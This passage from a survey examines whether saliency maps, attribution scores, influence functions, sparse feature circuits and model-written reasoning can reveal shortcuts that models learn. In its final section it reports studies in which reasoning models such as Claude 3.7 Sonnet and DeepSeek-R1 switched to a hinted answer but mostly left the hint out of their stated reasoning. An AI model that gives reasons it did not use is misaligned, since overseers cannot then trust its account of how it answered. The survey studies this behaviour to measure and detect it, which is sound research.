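| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

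On BERT, the gradient norm was clearly the best method. It scored at least 0.87 on all three datasets, while gradient times input never scored above 0.59. The gradient norm also did best in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's masking test. On the LSTM, however, when the rule involved two tokens, the gradient norm found only about half of them. A method that passes the test on one kind of model may therefore fail on another, or fail when the rule involves two tokens instead of one.

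The scores for integrated gradients also depend on which token serves as the blank input, a choice users may not think about. On BERT's single-token rule, the method scored 0.99 with the mask token but 0.28 with the padding token, which fills unused space in a batch of texts.

The rule about order is the closest to the judge example. An explanation that ranks tokens A and B highest gets full marks whichever comes first in the review, even though their order decides the label. Someone reading the explanation for one review would learn that two odd tokens mattered, but would have to compare reviews with A first and reviews with B first to learn how.

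Bastings and colleagues chose rules about particular tokens because highlighting is well suited to revealing such rules. They doubt that anyone could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. Their tokens are also easy to notice. Even a reader who had never heard of the shortcut would notice a nonsense token at the top of the ranking, much as a radiologist would notice a highlighted metal token on an X-ray. The overlap heuristic involves no such conspicuous token. Because every dataset had two labels, we can't tell from the experiment whether naming a foil would have helped.

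### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the planted feature if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. The figure had to be below 10% for a clean model.

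When an image contained the tag, the saliency maps marked it both for models that relied on the tag and for clean models. The table gives the similarity between each map and an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Images | Gradient, relies on tag | Gradient, clean | Guided backpropagation, relies on tag | Guided backpropagation, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
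| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that passes back only positive values. For dogs, the plain gradient marked the tag more clearly in the clean model than in the model that used the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, even for someone who suspects one. None of the methods reliably showed that a model used the blur.

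A user who does not suspect a shortcut may look only at images without the tag. The two models' maps for these images had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. By their own scale, 0.32 to 0.42 is fairly weak similarity, so the maps did change, but a user normally has no clean model to compare with the suspect one. It would also help to know how much the maps of two clean models differ.

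The same study tested concept activation, which measures whether moving a model's hidden vector towards a concept raises the score of a class. The user must supply examples of the concept. The method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for the two models were too similar to tell apart.

Finally, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, judged whether a classifier of dog breeds was fit for use. The researchers told some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

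| Explanation | Not told, clean model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, clean model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who knew about the shortcuts and saw the concept scores rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that no method worked for participants who had not been told about the shortcuts. That is right if "worked" means that participants rejected the model, but the ratings suggest a small effect. Uninformed participants who saw a saliency map or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the clean one, while those who saw no explanation rated both the same. A one-point difference in medians on a five-point scale is a coarse measure, so more study is needed to confirm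 the effect.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation do this. All of this work concerns images, where a reader can at least see the tag. Overlap is more like the blur, because it is not in one place in the input.

### A mathematical limit

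Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot guarantee an answer to the question of whether a model is sensitive to a given feature. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Both compare the input *x* with a baseline, such as a blank input or the average of the training data. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

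- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output for *x* minus the average output for the baseline.
- It is linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem also requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of *x* that the user is asking about, and that the possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside that neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second requirement.

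An invented example of a model with one input feature shows why the result holds. The input is *x* = 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness requires the score to be *f*(1) − *f*(0). The user wants to know whether the output changes when *x* moves slightly away from 1.

| Model | Output near *x* = 1 | Output at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | constant at 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 + 10(*x* − 1) | 0 | 2 |
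| C | constant at 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 + 10(*x* − 1) | 2 | 0 |

Models A and C ignore small changes, while B and D react strongly to them. The score depends only on what happens at 0, so it cannot separate the two pairs. Neither a high score nor a score of zero proves whether a model is sensitive.

The theorem states this in terms of two rates. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability that the user detects the behaviour in a model that has it. Specificity is the worst-case probability that the user clears a model that doesn't. For any way of drawing conclusions from the scores alone,

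specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user can do equally well by tossing a coin.

Contrastive scores do not escape the theorem. Let *z*(*t*) and *z*(*f*) be the logits of the target and the foil, and subtract the foil's scores from the target's. Each set of scores adds up to its own logit minus that logit's average over the baseline, so the differences add up to

[*z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*)] − average over the baseline of [*z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*)]

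The contrastive scores are therefore complete for the logit gap. Integrated gradients and SHAP are also linear, so subtracting one logit's scores from the other's gives exactly the scores the method would give for the gap itself. If both logits are sums of separate functions of each feature, the gap is too, and each feature's contrastive score depends only on that feature's function in each logit.

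The remaining condition also holds for the gap, because a network that can produce any piecewise linear logit can also produce any piecewise linear gap, for instance by keeping the foil's logit at zero. The theorem therefore applies to the gap as well, and *f* could stand for the gap throughout the table. Contrastive scores address a different question from scores for a single logit, but the same limits apply to what they can guarantee.

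The theorem covers only the worst case over all possible models, and training might favour models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on neural networks for five tabular and three image datasets, but none containing text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

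For text, people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing or different. A small change to a word's embedding rarely produces another word. If the baseline is the text without the word, and the word doesn't interact with others, a complete and linear score gives the exact effect of removing it. Overlap consists entirely of interactions between words, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

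The theorem doesn't cover erasure, gradient times input or the gradient norm, because none of them is complete in general. A plain gradient does reveal sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but that doesn't make gradient methods a good choice in general, as the results for gradient times input on BERT show.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and testing it by running the model many times. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of more than 0.01 when one feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials detect it with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. With ten features at once, it takes about 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. Such a test is reliable, but the user has to know which features to vary. HANS similarly varies word order, and McCoy and colleagues could build it only because they already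 suspected that models used the heuristics.

### From a prediction to the training examples

If a model learned a shortcut from its training data, the examples that taught it might give the shortcut away. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics to find them. Retraining a model without each example in turn would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the result from gradients. In the form that Han and colleagues used for BERT, the influence of training example *i* on a prediction is

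∇*L*(prediction) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*i*)

Here the gradients are with respect to the model's weights, *L* is the loss, and *H* is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. The score is positive if removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction.

The theory requires a simpler loss than BERT's, so Han and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining. When they removed the 10% of training pairs with the highest positive influence on an NLI prediction, the model's confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6% on average. Removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%. The estimates can therefore identify a group of important pairs, but the test doesn't confirm the rank of any single pair.

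One of their examples is almost the same as the case of the judge and the actor. The premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager", and BERT correctly answered "entailment". The training pair that most supported this answer had the sentence "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". All the most influential pairs had high overlap between premise and hypothesis, and some reversed the order of their parts, but none of those shown turns a passive sentence into an active one.

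This suggests a shortcut more strongly than any set of word scores, because a reader can see that the model drew on pairs that have nothing in common with the test pair except shared words. It could therefore lead a reader to suspect a shortcut that nobody had suspected before. But the reader has to work out what the pairs have in common, and Han and colleagues already knew about the overlap heuristic when they looked.

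The two kinds of explanation also conflicted on NLI. Training examples that contained the input's most salient word tended to have more influence in sentiment analysis but less in NLI. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that word scores suit tasks where single words provide the evidence. It could also mean that one of the methods is less accurate on NLI, and testing both on a planted shortcut would help to decide which.

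They also tested what happens when two shortcuts conflict by adding "not", a word that suggests non-entailment, to the hypotheses of entailed HANS pairs. The coefficient relating influence to overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the one for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. So the influential examples change when the shortcut in the input changes, but the researchers had to specify both shortcuts before they could measure this.

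Adebayo and colleagues found the same limit with images. When the model relied on the tag, tagged images made up a larger share of the most influential ones, but users could see this only if they chose a tagged test image. The method is also slow. One prediction took about ten minutes with 10,000 training pairs and only the last four of BERT's layers trained, and the full MNLI training set is nearly 40 times larger.

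### Disabling features inside the model

Another route looks for the shortcut in the model's internal vectors. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, divide these vectors into many features, of which only a few are active for any given text. Written out, a hidden vector is approximately

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is a fixed direction and each *a* is how active that feature is, usually zero. A second network learns the directions from the model's own hidden vectors, without labels. The researchers then estimate how much each feature contributes to the output, and read the texts that activate the most important ones to see what they represent.

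"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier could use either gender or profession, and relied heavily on gender. A person then reviewed its important features and set the activity of those that seemed to concern gender to zero. Afterwards, the classifier did much better on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

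The removal method that Jacovi and colleagues used on overlap needs examples labelled for the concept, so it can only confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects. Here, a person receives a list of features and decides which should not matter for the task. This is one of the few methods, along with Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, that can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected.

Gender is easy to recognize as a shortcut here because it plainly shouldn't decide who is a professor. A feature for shared words would look reasonable in an NLI model. The model's mistake is failing to combine that feature with other evidence, and a list of active features doesn't show which ones are missing. Disabling the shortcut also requires it to have features of its own. If one feature covered both word overlap and real evidence against "neutral", disabling it would mix up their effects, as removing a concept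 with a faulty probe does.

### Reasons the model writes itself

In a written explanation, a model can describe a relation between parts of the input, which word scores cannot show. For example, it could write that it answered "entailment" because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. But it is hard to know whether the model used the reason it gave.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared explanations written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with evidence from a simple linear classifier. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to sort news articles and short descriptions by subject. For each text, the classifier supplied the words that counted for and against its own prediction. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones than when it was wrong.

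Patil suggests that the explanations track evidence in the text rather than being made up afterwards. A simpler reading is that DeepSeek-R1 always quotes words that suit its own answer, whether or not it used them, which would produce the same pattern. Suppose the linear classifier correctly calls a review positive and DeepSeek-R1 calls it negative, citing the word "boring". The study would record "boring" as a contradicting word because it counts against the classifier's prediction.

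Patil also removed the words from the news articles and ran DeepSeek-R1 again. Its accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without random words and 87.7% without the contradicting words, so the supporting words as a group made little difference. As Patil acknowledges, the study measures agreement with outside evidence rather than faithfulness. It also could not detect the overlap heuristic, because the linear classifier uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words.

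Planting a shortcut allows a more direct test. Turpin and colleagues (2023), cited by Patil, found that written reasoning can leave out a factor that biased the answer and justify the wrong answer on other grounds. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied a similar test to models that reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they assumed it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These rates may not hold for newer models.

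These rates make a mention of a hint much stronger evidence than the absence of one. When the reasoning mentions a hint, the reader learns about a shortcut without having suspected it, which no other method in this section offers with so little effort. The reader learns little from reasoning that doesn't mention one. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model used some shortcut, and that it mentions a shortcut 25% of the time when it uses one and never otherwise. After reading an explanation that doesn't mention a shortcut, the reader should still put the chance at 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5), or about 43%.

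The overlap heuristic may be harder for a model to report than a hint, which is a sentence in the prompt that the model can quote. Training builds the heuristic into the weights, and it need not correspond to anything the model can put into words. Similarly, models often fail to predict which edits would change their own answers. When asked about the judge and the actor, a model that uses the heuristic might write a correct sentence about passives because such sentences are common in its training data. Asking about the swapped premise as well would help reveal the shortcut, since the same sentence would then be false.

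Reasoning can affect the answer if it comes first, because the model then computes the answer from input that includes the reasoning. Researchers test whether it does in two main ways. Contextual tests change the text, for example by deleting a step and checking whether the answer changes. Parametric tests change the model's weights, for example by training it to forget the content of a step. The two kinds of test can give different results. If deleting the sentence about passives leaves the answer the same, the sentence may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have worked out the same thing again without writing it down.

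The measures themselves therefore need testing. Patil cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that many of them measure a model's self-consistency rather than the faithfulness of its explanations. A model that always follows the overlap heuristic and always gives the same false reason would be perfectly consistent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents a framework for checking the reliability of existing measures of written reasoning, both contextual and parametric. Planted shortcuts would be a natural standard for such checks, because the researcher knows what the explanation should mention.
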